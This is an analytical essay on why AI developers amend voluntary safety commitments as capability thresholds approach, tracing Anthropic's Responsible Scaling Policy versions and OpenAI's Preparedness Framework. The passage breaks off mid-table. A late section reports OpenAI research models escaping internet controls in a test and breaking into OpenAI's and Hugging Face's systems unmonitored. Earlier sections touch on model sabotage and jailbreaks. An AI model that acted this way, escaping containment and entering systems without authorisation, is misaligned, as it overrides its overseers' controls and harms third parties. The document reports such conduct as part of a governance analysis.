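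The fourth premise could still fail if the penalty at the crossing were large enough. Staff might resign, customers might leave and governments might step in. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines a similar question, whether the United States could credibly promise not to use very powerful AI to threaten its adversaries' survival. A penalty works only if it exceeds the gain from breaking the promise, and that gain grows with the power the technology confers. A sum that looks enormous today may look trivial to a country that AI has made far richer. The promisor's aims may also change, because new people take over or because power changes the people already there.

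An AI company is much weaker than a state. It is still subject to courts and needs customers, so ordinary penalties should keep more of their force. But they are likely to lose some of it here too. A fine that would have deterred a company worth $4 billion is a small expense for one worth $965 billion.

Which act is penalized also matters. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) models a race in which developers may agree beforehand to act safely. If a developer agrees and then takes risks, its partner can slow it down, though this also slows the partner, or an outside institution such as the European Union can do so. A developer that never agreed goes unpunished however many risks it takes. The commitment in this model lasts for the whole race, but a real company can withdraw its promise before taking the risk, and so avoid the penalty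 if only breaches are punished.

### The danger also comes closer

A company nearing a threshold also has new reasons to be careful, because the threshold marks a level of danger. Its staff have watched the model do alarming things, governments and journalists pay closer attention, and a disaster could ruin the company along with everyone else. If these reasons strengthen faster than the cost of a pause rises, the pressure to amend will fall as the company approaches the threshold. This is the strongest objection to the argument, because it accepts that all the costs rise but still denies that the pressure peaks near the threshold.

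There is some evidence that pressure to amend peaks near a threshold. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic tells prospective investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports that in 2025 several developers announced that new models had set off early warnings, or that they could not rule out a threshold crossing. Fortune (2026) describes a federal order issued after Anthropic released its model Fable and researchers at Amazon got information about software vulnerabilities from it by rephrasing a question. The article suggests that OpenAI might now hesitate to release its next model, for fear that a similar order would cost it billions.

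Fudenberg and Koh formalize the objection. In their model, the risk can grow as capabilities get further ahead of safety research, and a leading firm that follows the pacing strategy stops once that gap reaches a certain size, purely to protect its profits.

In practice, though, the danger may not be clear when a model crosses a threshold. Anthropic expected its thresholds to be much less ambiguous than they turned out to be. Its models came to pass most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests could not establish that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were also ambiguous, and by the time such studies finish, there are more powerful models. Karnofsky writes that nine months after the company activated its stricter safeguards, it still had no compelling evidence of high risk. Managers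 in that position know roughly what they would give up by pausing but have only a vague idea of what harm a pause would prevent.

People may also get used to a danger that arrives gradually. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* compares this to the fable of the frog in slowly heating water. It proposes that developers honour commitments they should have made earlier, now that models have arguably reached the milestones those commitments would have named. It argues that a model that looks potentially dangerous is reason enough to pause, even if it has not definitely reached a milestone.

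Even a badly frightened company may see no point in pausing alone if it believes, as Anthropic argues in its current policy, that the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace.

Finally, scrutiny makes both amending and carrying on less attractive. If most of the scrutiny comes at the crossing, the company can avoid it by amending earlier. The net effect of these forces depends on their sizes, which is easier to follow with an example.

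### An illustration with numbers

The following figures are only an illustration. They all measure value to the developer, in the same arbitrary unit.

- Being believed is worth 10.
- With probability p = 0.3, a model reaches the threshold before the safeguards are ready.
- If that happens, pausing costs the developer 40 and spares it 15 in harm, so the net cost is 25.
- Amending the promise costs 20 at the crossing and 10 at any earlier time.

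The last assumption reflects Karnofsky's answer when asked why Anthropic had not delayed its decision until the last possible moment. He said such a late change might send other developers a much worse signal than a principled revision, and that the last possible moment could come fairly soon.

At the start, the promise is worth making even for a developer that intends to keep it. The developer gains 10 and expects to lose 0.3 × 25 = 7.5, for an expected net gain of 2.5. But if a model reaches the threshold before the safeguards are ready, the developer loses 25 by complying and only 20 by amending, so it amends.

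A developer that looks ahead will anticipate this. If it waits, it will lose 20 with probability p, an expected loss of 20p. If it amends now, it will lose 10 for certain. When p is 0.3, the expected loss from waiting is only 6, so the developer leaves its promise alone. If progress is faster than it expected, or work on the safeguards is slower, p will rise. Once p passes 0.5, the expected loss from waiting exceeds 10 and the developer amends, although no model has yet reached the threshold.

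If the penalty for amending at the crossing rises from 20 to 30, complying costs less than amending, at 25, so a developer that still has its promise at the crossing will keep it. But because the developer now expects to bear the cost of a pause, its expected cost of waiting rises from 20p to 25p. It will amend early once 25p exceeds 10, or when p passes 0.4. The heavier penalty therefore brings the amendment forward. Raising it again, even to 100, would make no difference, since the developer would still comply at the crossing at a cost of 25.

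With the original figures, the pressure to amend is greatest just before the crossing. When the crossing is almost certain, amending now instead of later saves the developer nearly 10. At the crossing, amending instead of complying saves it only 5. Anyone watching for weakened commitments should therefore look before the crossing as well as at it. They should also expect a penalty that applies only at the crossing to make developers amend earlier.

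Early amendment also tends to remove a promise in the cases where it would have mattered. Suppose that p starts at 0.3 and everyone knows that a year of research will move it to either 0.6 or zero, with equal probability. If p falls to zero, the developer keeps its promise and never has to act on it. If p rises to 0.6, waiting would cost 12 and amending would cost 10, so the developer amends. The developer knew from the start that both outcomes were possible, so this is still time inconsistency and not a response to news.

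The reader who replied to Karnofsky says they had repeatedly told people that Anthropic would change its next set of security requirements before it had to meet them. Anthropic wrote in its announcement that it chose to restructure the policy "before we reach these higher levels". One case proves little, and Karnofsky gives another reason for haste. He says the old policy was distorting the company's work on risk every day. The illustration leaves out daily problems of this kind. If they grow as the threshold approaches, a developer will amend sooner than the figures imply.

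The prediction depends on early amendments drawing a smaller penalty than late ones, even when the threshold is already close. Suppose instead that the penalty for amending rose steadily with p, from 10 when a crossing was impossible to 20 when it was certain. At p = 0.6, the penalty for amending would be 16 and the expected penalty for waiting would be 12. Waiting would carry the smaller expected penalty at every p below 1, so the developer would not amend until the crossing. Outsiders could create this pattern by judging an amendment more harshly the nearer the threshold was, but they would need to know how near it was, and the developer usually knows that first.

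When test results are ambiguous, the developer may also be able to leave the framework unchanged and decline to say that the model has crossed the threshold. If it loses 8 by doing this, it will never amend, because even if the model were certain to cross, it would lose less than by amending early. An outsider comparing versions of the framework would then see no change.

### If the developer bears more of the harm

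The objection about danger depends on the figure of 15, the harm that a pause spares the developer. This figure would be higher if the developer were liable for more of the damage its models caused, or if its managers cared more about the people harmed. With the penalties back at 20 and 10, the outcome changes as follows.

| Harm a pause spares the developer | Net cost of pausing | What it does at the crossing | When it amends early |
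|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 35 | Amends | p above 0.5 |
| 15 | 25 | Amends | p above 0.5 |
| 25 | 15 | Pauses | p above 0.67 |
| 30 | 10 | Pauses | Never |
| 45 | −5 | Pauses, even without a promise | Never |

An increase from 5 to 15 changes nothing, because the developer would amend at the crossing either way. Above 20, the developer does better by pausing than by amending. A developer that bears 25 will therefore pause if its promise is still in force at the crossing, but it may amend before then. At 30 or more, it keeps the promise however likely the crossing becomes. Fudenberg and Koh expect an effect in the same direction. The firms in their model count only lost profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that also counted losses to society would find it easier to hold back.

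A heavier penalty at the crossing and a larger share of the harm can each make the developer pause once it gets there, but they affect early amendment differently. The penalty encourages it by making waiting less attractive. A developer that bears more of the harm gives up less by complying, so it has less reason to amend.

However, the developer has to expect this. Suppose it estimates the harm at 15 while the threshold is some way off, but would estimate it at 25 after seeing what the finished model could do. If it foresaw this change, it would not amend until p passed 0.67; otherwise it would amend at 0.5, before seeing the evidence that would have persuaded it to pause.

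A developer also gains less from pausing if a rival is about to release an equally dangerous model. The pause would then prevent little harm, so the developer would benefit little even if it had to bear much of the damage. Making a company liable for everything its own models do would give it a stronger reason to pause in that case, because it would avoid that liability whatever its rivals did.

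## Anthropic's amendments from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic has published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023. It introduced stricter safeguards under the policy in May 2025, dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, and told investors in November 2026 that it had met its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. These events are the first hard test of the argument about thresholds.

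### Two promises from 2023

The first version centered on AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 covered the models that existed at the time. ASL-3 was a stricter set of protections for models that could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became too capable for the safeguards it had ready. It also promised to define the tests for each level by the time it developed models at the level below, so it would have tests for ASL-4 before it had an ASL-3 model.

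The promise to define the next level supported the promise to pause. A duty to stop until safeguards are adequate has little force if nobody has written down which models trigger it or what "adequate" means, because the company will then settle both questions when it most wants to continue.

In 2023 Anthropic deliberately left ASL-4 and higher levels largely undefined, hoping to fill them in later. It recognised that some of the safeguards needed at those levels, such as preventing misuse by states, would probably be difficult or impossible for one company to achieve alone. It hoped that governments would see the danger by then and help.

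Version 2.0, in October 2024, kept the promise not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards but loosened the rules for deciding when that promise applied. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) explains the earlier revisions in its changelog. The first policy had required a safety buffer, equivalent to a sixfold increase in scale, between a tested model and the danger level. Anthropic found it could not predict such a buffer with confidence, and under Version 2.0 it asked staff only for informal estimates. It also stopped naming the tests in advance and having the board approve them. Instead, staff would argue for each model that it was still far enough from each threshold.

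Under the first policy, a model that could survive and copy itself without human help would automatically have triggered ASL-3 safeguards. Version 2.0 replaced this trigger with a "checkpoint" that called for more testing and faster preparation. Anthropic had concluded that such abilities, at the level it first had in mind, did not need ASL-3 safeguards. The same revision added a threshold for models that significantly advance AI research.

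A new footnote also allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent protections, since Anthropic would then add little to the danger. The first version had foreseen exceptions only in an extreme emergency.

Learning from experience explains most of version 2.0 well. Anthropic had spent a year running the tests, and many of its reasons concern things it could learn only by running them. Experience explains the footnote less well, because Anthropic already knew in 2023 that it had rivals, and it learned nothing from a year of testing its own models about what to do if those rivals were careless. A collective action problem explains that change better. Neither change shows the company avoiding a burdensome duty that was about to take effect.

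Anthropic dropped its promise to define the next level in version 2.1, on 31 March 2025. It explained that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels", and promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. In the same update, it still defined more of what lay beyond ASL-3. It added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop weapons, and split the AI research threshold in two, with a lower level for automating the work of an entry-level researcher and a higher one for dramatically accelerating progress.

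Anthropic would soon have to meet its earlier commitment. Bloomberg Businessweek reports that in mid-February, days before the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, senior members of the safety team warned Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that without the right safeguards people could use the model to help create biological weapons. Rivals were rushing to release their own models at the time. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards seven weeks after version 2.1.

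The timing fits the argument about thresholds, but the cost of keeping the commitment is less obvious, since writing definitions takes little money. The definitions would have mattered later because they would have set the terms of the next pause, which would have been much more expensive. Still, Anthropic may have found that its scheme of levels did not suit the dangers, and the new thresholds it wrote that month are some evidence of this.

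### The security standard in May 2025

On 14 May 2025 Anthropic made what it called "a minor revision" to the ASL-3 Security Standard, which covers the theft of a model's weights. The standard had previously excluded only one kind of insider from the threats it had to protect against: "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning highly skilled people with access whom a foreign government has recruited or coerced. The revised standard excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. On 22 May Anthropic activated ASL-3 safeguards for a new model, Claude Opus 4.

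Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, disagreed. He wrote that Anthropic had quietly weakened its security requirements a week before announcing that it had put the protections in place, and that a company was not supposed to loosen its safety policy at the last minute in order to meet it. He also thought the exclusion might cover many people, since a large share of a company's technical staff may have access to systems that handle the weights.

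Anthropic's justification is based on how it expected a disaster to happen. ASL-3 is mainly a defence against biological and chemical weapons. The company worried about large numbers of people using a model without its safeguards, which is more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, one that works on almost any request, than through theft of the weights. Few employees can steal the weights, so in Anthropic's view they add little to the risk. The other relevant danger was a model sabotaging the company from inside, which requires no theft.

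This argument is serious, but it overlooks that an employee who stole the weights could publish or sell them, giving large numbers of people the model without safeguards. Anthropic judged this path less likely than a jailbreak, but that does not make it negligible. Anthropic could also have made the argument in October 2024, when version 2.0 set out which attackers the standard was meant to stop, because it did not depend on events in May 2025.

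The episode is good evidence that a developer can amend its framework and may find this easier than complying. Anthropic announced the change in a short note, whereas defending the weights against its own skilled staff might have meant restricting their daily work or holding back the model. The timing could also have an innocent explanation, since a company reads its own rules most closely just before declaring that it has met them, and so will find drafting errors then. If that were the whole explanation, last-minute corrections should tighten the rules about as often as they loosen them, but this one loosened them.

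Anthropic also accepted the larger duty, activating the safeguards as a precaution although it was not certain that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. It built classifiers, programs that check what users ask and what the model answers, to block dangerous material. A company determined to avoid every burden could have declared the evidence inconclusive. Anthropic complied with most of a manageable duty and amended a part that it might not have met.

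### What version 3.0 removed and added

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0. The new version dropped Anthropic's promise to bring the risk from its own models down to an acceptable level whatever other developers did, along with the duty to pause if it failed to do so.

Anthropic also dropped its lists of required controls for future models. It now asks for "a strong argument" that a danger is contained, because it cannot yet specify which tests will show a model has passed a threshold or which safeguards will be enough. Anthropic acknowledges the drawback that developers may have very different ideas of a good argument.

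In return, Anthropic took on new duties to inform the public. Its Risk Reports must cover every public model and any internal model that could pose significantly greater risks, including any it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. It must also acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if other companies' models pose much the same risk.

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. The company describes them as "not hard commitments", but says it will try not to make a goal less ambitious simply because it cannot meet it.

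Outside reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and nobody working on the review may have a close personal relationship with anyone at the company. Reviewers see a nearly unredacted version of the Risk Report. In February 2026, no Anthropic model was capable enough for the review to be required.

In an appendix on competitors, Anthropic promises a significant effort to match a rival's safeguard if it is much better than Anthropic's own and Anthropic could adopt it at no greater cost. Anthropic would delay its work in two other situations, but it does not promise to do so in this one.

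Outsiders learn more from these additions than they did from the old policy. The additions stop a model only in the two situations that depend on rivals. A bad Risk Report might embarrass Anthropic into stopping, but its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer would normally make that decision.

### How near the thresholds were

Two weeks earlier, on 10 February, Anthropic had published its judgement that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower AI research threshold, which concerned the work of an entry-level researcher. But the company wrote that ruling out that level of capability was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would have liked. It had said much the same in the system cards (the safety documents it issues with its models) for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

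Crossing that threshold would have been manageable for Anthropic. It would have had to write a case identifying the main risks from a model with harmful goals of its own and explaining how it had reduced them. It had already promised a similar report for every new model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, and it published the one for Opus 4.6 that day.

The duties that would have been too burdensome had not yet taken effect. As most readers understood the old policy, they included protecting the weights from state-backed hackers, which Karnofsky thought might require a years-long pause. Anthropic cites a report by the research institute RAND, which judged that the strongest level of security, against the most capable states' highest-priority operations, was "currently not possible".

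So Anthropic, like the developer in the numerical illustration, amended its policy when it was nearing the thresholds with demanding requirements but had not yet reached them. In the new policy, it warned against one developer pausing while others continued. "Although this situation has not yet arisen", Anthropic wrote, it was likely enough to prepare for.

Version 3.0 also dropped the threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's work, a capability Anthropic was struggling to rule out. Its only remaining threshold for AI research requires a dramatic acceleration of that research. A new sabotage threshold covers some of the same danger. It applies when the company relies on its models so heavily that they could do irreversible harm. For that threshold, Anthropic plans to describe the risk and its precautions in the Risk Reports.

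### The argument over version 3.0

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, told *TIME* that stopping training while competitors continued would help nobody. In its announcement, the company listed three difficulties: its tests gave ambiguous results, which weakened the public case for action; the political climate had turned against regulation; and it could hardly meet the most demanding requirements alone. It had considered defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that it could easily comply, but decided that this would undermine the policy's purpose.

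Of the reasons given, the ambiguity of the tests is the most likely to have been new information. The political climate was also partly new, but a plan that depended on government help could have specified what the company would do without it, and in 2023 Anthropic left that open. The company had foreseen the difficulty of acting alone from the beginning, so time inconsistency explains that reason better than new information does.

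Kaplan's reason points to a collective action problem. The competitor appendix gives his explanation some support, because in it Anthropic promises to delay its work if its own protections are weaker and every rival with a comparable model has strong ones. A developer that simply no longer wanted to pause would have no reason to make this promise. However, the promise doesn't require Anthropic to do anything until it finds "strong evidence" that its rivals qualify, and Anthropic judges the evidence. The promise is another if-then commitment, and the board can amend it like the others.

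The two explanations are compatible. Anthropic would have lost ground to competitors by pausing, and it had already received most of the benefits of promising to pause. Nobody knows what it would have done without competitors, so we cannot tell the two explanations apart from its behaviour. The claim that Anthropic never meant any of its commitments fits the evidence worst, because the company paid for the ASL-3 safeguards, spent a year rewriting its policy, and announced the rewrite's most important effect itself.

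Karnofsky also argues that people had misunderstood what kind of document the policy was. Anthropic had always called it a living document, and the board could always change it. He had hoped, among other things, that regulators would treat companies' voluntary practices under such policies as a minimum for future rules. A practice can serve that purpose even if the company hasn't irrevocably committed to it.

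Critics replied that Anthropic's own staff had described the policy as much firmer. In October 2023, for example, Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger published an essay titled *RSPs are pauses done right*.

The board could change the policy, but many people believed that it would not use this power to escape a burdensome duty. Having the power does not excuse Anthropic from that expectation. If outsiders had treated the policy as freely revisable from the beginning, they would have trusted it less, and Anthropic would have gained less from it. Any misunderstanding worked in the company's favour for more than two years. Freedom to amend is also a premise of the argument about thresholds, so it explains how Anthropic could drop the promise but not why it did so in February 2026.

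### Later versions and a harder threshold

Anthropic amended the policy four more times by July, and some of the changes tightened it. Version 3.2, on 29 April, entitled the Long-Term Benefit Trust to regular briefings and gave it the power to request a review and approve the choice of outside reviewers.

Anthropic rewrote the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in version 3.3, on 26 May. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) had set the threshold at models that could "significantly help" a capable team cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. By version 3.4, a model must be able to replace one of the few hundred leading specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit, but the damage need only be comparable to that of COVID-19. The change raises the ability required and lowers the harm required, so it is hard to say whether a model would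 now reach the threshold earlier or later.

The change to the AI research threshold is easier to judge. In both versions, the threshold is met if a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the speed of AI progress, with automation of research plausibly a large part of the cause. Anthropic made the second test harder to meet between April and July, as its text of 8 July shows.

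| | Version 3.1, April 2026 | Version 3.4, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Progress must be twice as fast as | The rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI | Both that rate and the fastest rate it has seen without such help, over at least three generations of models |
| If the trend continues, progress | Could speed up further | Seems likely to speed up further |

Suppose Anthropic expects that an index of AI capability would rise by 10 points a year without help from AI, but the index once rose by 14 points a year over three generations of models. The threshold would then be 20 points a year under the April text and 28 under the July text. A company progressing at 24 points a year would have crossed only the April threshold.

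A reasonable argument for the stricter test is that progress sometimes speeds up for reasons other than automation, and a company that ignored its own earlier fast periods might wrongly attribute a new one to automation. But the change also weakens a commitment by narrowing it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an "updated threshold for automation of AI R&D" among the changes to the policy.

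METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined the models Anthropic had on 15 July, a week after version 3.4 took effect. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from these models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes how narrow the margin was. Anthropic had reported in August that progress was speeding up by less than a factor of 2, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the unredacted report. Most of the researchers concerned, at both METR and Anthropic, still leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold in July. With a result that close to 2, the choice of baseline could easily determine whether the models were judged to have crossed it.

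The episode supports the premise that a developer can amend its text, and shows that it can do so without changing any of its duties. Anyone who checked only what Anthropic promised to do at the threshold would have seen no change. The episode gives less support to the premise about cost. By July, crossing the threshold no longer meant a pause, so Anthropic had much less to avoid by amending the text than it would have had a year earlier. A wish to measure the right thing may be enough to explain the change.

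### The crossing in November 2026

Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October and revised the filing twice in the next two weeks. On 2 November it warned investors that it "may imminently meet" the AI research threshold. On 9 November it wrote in the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that it did not think the model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. On 10 November it reported that it had met the threshold. Zinner notes that Anthropic based this decision on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress.

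Outsiders had few ways to check this. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November, and ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported the same day that the company was developing AI twice as fast as a year earlier. But Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

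Anthropic announced that the threshold had been crossed before any released model had clearly reached it, though the company could have waited while the evidence was ambiguous. Securities law may have contributed to the decision, since a company can be liable for misleading investors in a prospectus.

The February amendment may have mattered too, because it had eased the pressure Karnofsky had complained of to judge models safe. The threshold now called for ambitious security projects, central records of all important development work, systematic tests of the models' aims and a Risk Report on the results, with outside review. Anthropic had already finished one of the planned measures. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that on 6 October it met its goal of developing an internal method for finding jailbreaks that is at least as effective as the efforts of everyone in its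 bug bounty programme. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reports that the company announced the day before its shares began trading that it had activated part of its policy.

The choice would have been harder if the old promise had still been in force. Less than nine months after giving up its promise to pause, Anthropic met a threshold that resembles the higher of the two it set in March 2025, which was for dramatic acceleration. Under the old policy, it might have argued that no existing model had crossed the threshold, and the duty would have applied to the next one. Even so, Anthropic dropped the promise shortly before the period when it was most likely to matter. The argument about thresholds predicts this pattern, but the pattern also fits a company that foresaw a collective action problem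 and said so.

### The pause of 30 November

Amodei had begun to call for a slower pace in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that recent months had convinced him that prevention needed time to keep up, partly because AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. This supports the objection that a company may grow more careful as danger approaches.

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its latest model by at least six weeks to strengthen security and alignment, though no particular incident had prompted the delay (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). The first stage of training moved from November to January (Gangwar, 2026, *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*). Amodei said he might extend the delay if progress on safety was unsatisfactory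 by then (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

Eadicicco (2026) writes in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models. WORLD's *Anthropic pauses widespread release of new advanced AI models* (2026) adds that the pause will last until the company has better internal systems for flagging harm. This pause is probably separate from the delay in training.

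The policy required neither. Version 3.4, still in force in mid-November, obliges Anthropic to delay its work in only two situations. The first is when it has a clear lead. Anthropic had arguably met half of that condition by announcing that it had reached the AI research threshold, but it also needed clear evidence that no competitor would reach it soon, and it was telling investors how strong its competitors were. The second is when every competitor with a model that capable can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. Amodei was asking for laws to make companies do this, which suggests that he did not think they all did. He invoked neither condition, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) he describes Anthropic's steps as "voluntary and unilateral". The policy left Anthropic free to take them, as it had made explicit in April.

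The pause is evidence against any prediction that a company near a threshold will never hold back by choice. It is weaker evidence about promises, because Anthropic had not promised to pause, so nobody could have relied on it in advance. The company can also end the pause when it likes.

The delay also seems to have cost Anthropic little. The company had raised $81 billion in its share sale eleven days earlier, and Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that its shares jumped on the news. Investors may have expected the delay to cost little, or they may have welcomed the caution. They might react differently to an open-ended pause.

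Amodei did add one rule for the future. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on improving later models. He called this an experiment and a small first step. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers it hopelessly inadequate. He supposes for the sake of argument that self-improving AI would need six more generations of models to reach the level he fears, in which case the waits would total twelve weeks.

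In November Anthropic chose a six-week delay, with an option to extend it, whereas keeping its old promise could have meant stopping for years.

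## OpenAI and the Critical cybersecurity threshold

Anthropic had promised to pause, but it dropped that promise before any of its models reached the level at which keeping it would have been hardest. OpenAI still had a similar promise in force on 7 August 2026, when it announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in its forthcoming model Astra. Less than four weeks later it released Astra to the public, with the promise still in place but not fully written.

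### What OpenAI promised at the Critical level

In its first Preparedness Framework, OpenAI (2023) rated each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical, once without safeguards and once with them. For the second rating, staff repeated the capability tests with the safeguards in place. OpenAI would continue developing a model only if this second rating was high or lower. The rule was crude, but anyone could see what result would allow work to continue on a model rated critical without safeguards.

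In version 2, published in April 2025, OpenAI called the repeated tests a flawed approach and asked its staff to assess each safeguard separately. This was probably an improvement, because a model that refuses to answer a test will score low but may still give the dangerous answer to someone who finds a jailbreak. But without the second rating, OpenAI had no description of what safeguards would be enough at the Critical level, and the example safeguards in the appendix are all for the High level.

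The instruction to "halt further development" at the Critical level applies only until OpenAI has specified a standard, so the company can end the halt by writing one. After that, a general rule requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development. How much this constrains OpenAI depends on how demanding its standard is. OpenAI also placed the instruction in a column headed "guidelines", and did not say whether the halt extends to successors of the model that reached the threshold.

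The 2025 commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* lists the response to Critical capabilities among the things OpenAI had not yet worked out. *Independent evaluation bodies must make the threshold determinations* objects that OpenAI certifies its own models against the thresholds even though its business depends on continuing development.

OpenAI had promised to review the Preparedness Framework at least once a year. In May 2026, when it published its separate document for regulators, it wrote that the framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. In August, the framework's text had not changed since April 2025.

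Version 2 had also weakened the framework in other places. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a catastrophic risk because it did not fit the new definition of severe harm, which required the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It moved nuclear risks and some forms of autonomy to a list of subjects for further research, with looser requirements. It did strengthen the framework by adding the Safeguards Reports. OpenAI wrote then that it was "on the cusp" of systems that could create meaningful risks of severe harm, and two months later it announced that its models were approaching the High threshold in biology. The changes therefore came shortly before the framework's requirements began to matter, which is consistent with the argument about thresholds, though a company would also want to put its rules in order at that point.

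### If a rival goes first

Version 2 also lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if a rival's High or Critical model lacks comparable protections. OpenAI argues that such a model raises the danger for everyone and limits how much OpenAI can reduce it alone. Among other conditions, OpenAI must keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information to support its claim that they are.

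Suppose OpenAI's protections stand at 10 on some scale, and a rival releases an equally capable model with protections of 4. If the other conditions hold, OpenAI may lower its protections to 5 but not to 4. A rival with the same clause in its own framework could not respond by lowering its protections, because they are already weaker than OpenAI's, so the two companies cannot undercut each other step by step. But if a third company releases a similar model with protections of 1, OpenAI may be able to lower its protections again, because the limit depends on the frontier developer with the weakest protections.

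OpenAI weakened its framework in 2025 by adding the clause, which the first version did not have. It did at least draw attention to the clause and its conditions in its announcement of the new version, *Updating our Preparedness Framework*.

Rivals' conduct can also affect OpenAI's decisions less visibly. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the risk that other companies' models already create. OpenAI has not promised to announce when this changes the outcome. None of OpenAI's main announcements about Astra invoked the rival clause, but outsiders cannot tell how much weight the group gave to rivals' models in its ordinary assessment.

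### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

Six months before Astra, OpenAI first had to apply the cybersecurity rules at the High level, one below Critical. On 5 February 2026 it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Altman wrote that it was the company's first model that "hits 'high' for cybersecurity", as Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex*, the safety report published with the model, was more cautious. It stated that OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold, but was treating it as High and activating the associated safeguards.

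The Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks AI companies' safety policies, accused OpenAI of deploying the model without one of those safeguards, the protection against harmful behaviour by the model itself that was due before large-scale use inside the company. It said this broke California's law on safety frameworks. OpenAI replied that the watchdog had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous", according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI said it had tried to clarify its intent in the model's safety report, where it wrote that the protection was needed only if strong cyber capabilities were combined with long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of harmful steps without human direction.

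The text gives OpenAI's reading some support. In version 2, OpenAI wrote that the danger of a model bypassing the company's own controls arises "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. But this condition appears in the description of the risk, not in the list of required safeguards beside it, so the Midas Project's reading is the more natural one.

Version 2 also allows OpenAI to satisfy the safeguard requirement by showing through tests that a model cannot act autonomously. Under the watchdog's reading, OpenAI had to produce that evidence before using the model widely inside the company. OpenAI read the requirement as applying only if the model could act autonomously. In practice, the readings differed mostly over whether OpenAI had to prove that the model lacked autonomy, and a company in a hurry to release a model benefits from not having to prove this.

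OpenAI reinterpreted its framework, whichever side's reading of the text was better. It left the framework unchanged and explained in a document about one model why a duty did not apply to that model. The explanation became widely known because a watchdog objected. The Midas Project discusses the case under the heading "Evading the rules" in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, and argues more generally that safety commitments seem to give way whenever they conflict with releasing a model. Astra is a harder case for that claim because OpenAI did delay it.

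### The breach in July

In early July 2026, during an internal test of hacking ability, OpenAI's models bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into part of OpenAI's research systems and into those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026). Astra was not involved.

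The breach raised the possibility that OpenAI had already passed its Critical threshold without saying so. On 25 July, Fortune (2026) reported that safety experts thought the company might have crossed its own red lines. One test for Critical is whether a model can devise new attacks on well-protected targets from only a high-level goal. OpenAI acknowledges in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, its later call for shared rules, that nobody had instructed the agents to attack Hugging Face. Whether the systems they entered were well protected, and the attack new enough, is a matter of judgment. OpenAI has designated no model before Astra as Critical, so if the experts were right, its duty to halt began a month earlier than it said.

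Some of them also questioned whether OpenAI had properly implemented the protection disputed in February. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said this was because it had underestimated what the model could do, Constantin reported. This does not show that OpenAI breached the framework, since a test may not count as large-scale internal deployment. OpenAI later found that the safeguards on its released models would have prevented the incident, so it had known how to build adequate protection but had not applied it to the research model.

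### From the first warning to release

Pressure to act on safety was already high when the Astra test results came in. OpenAI reached its conclusion on the night of 6 August and announced it the next day.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI concluded or did | State of its work |
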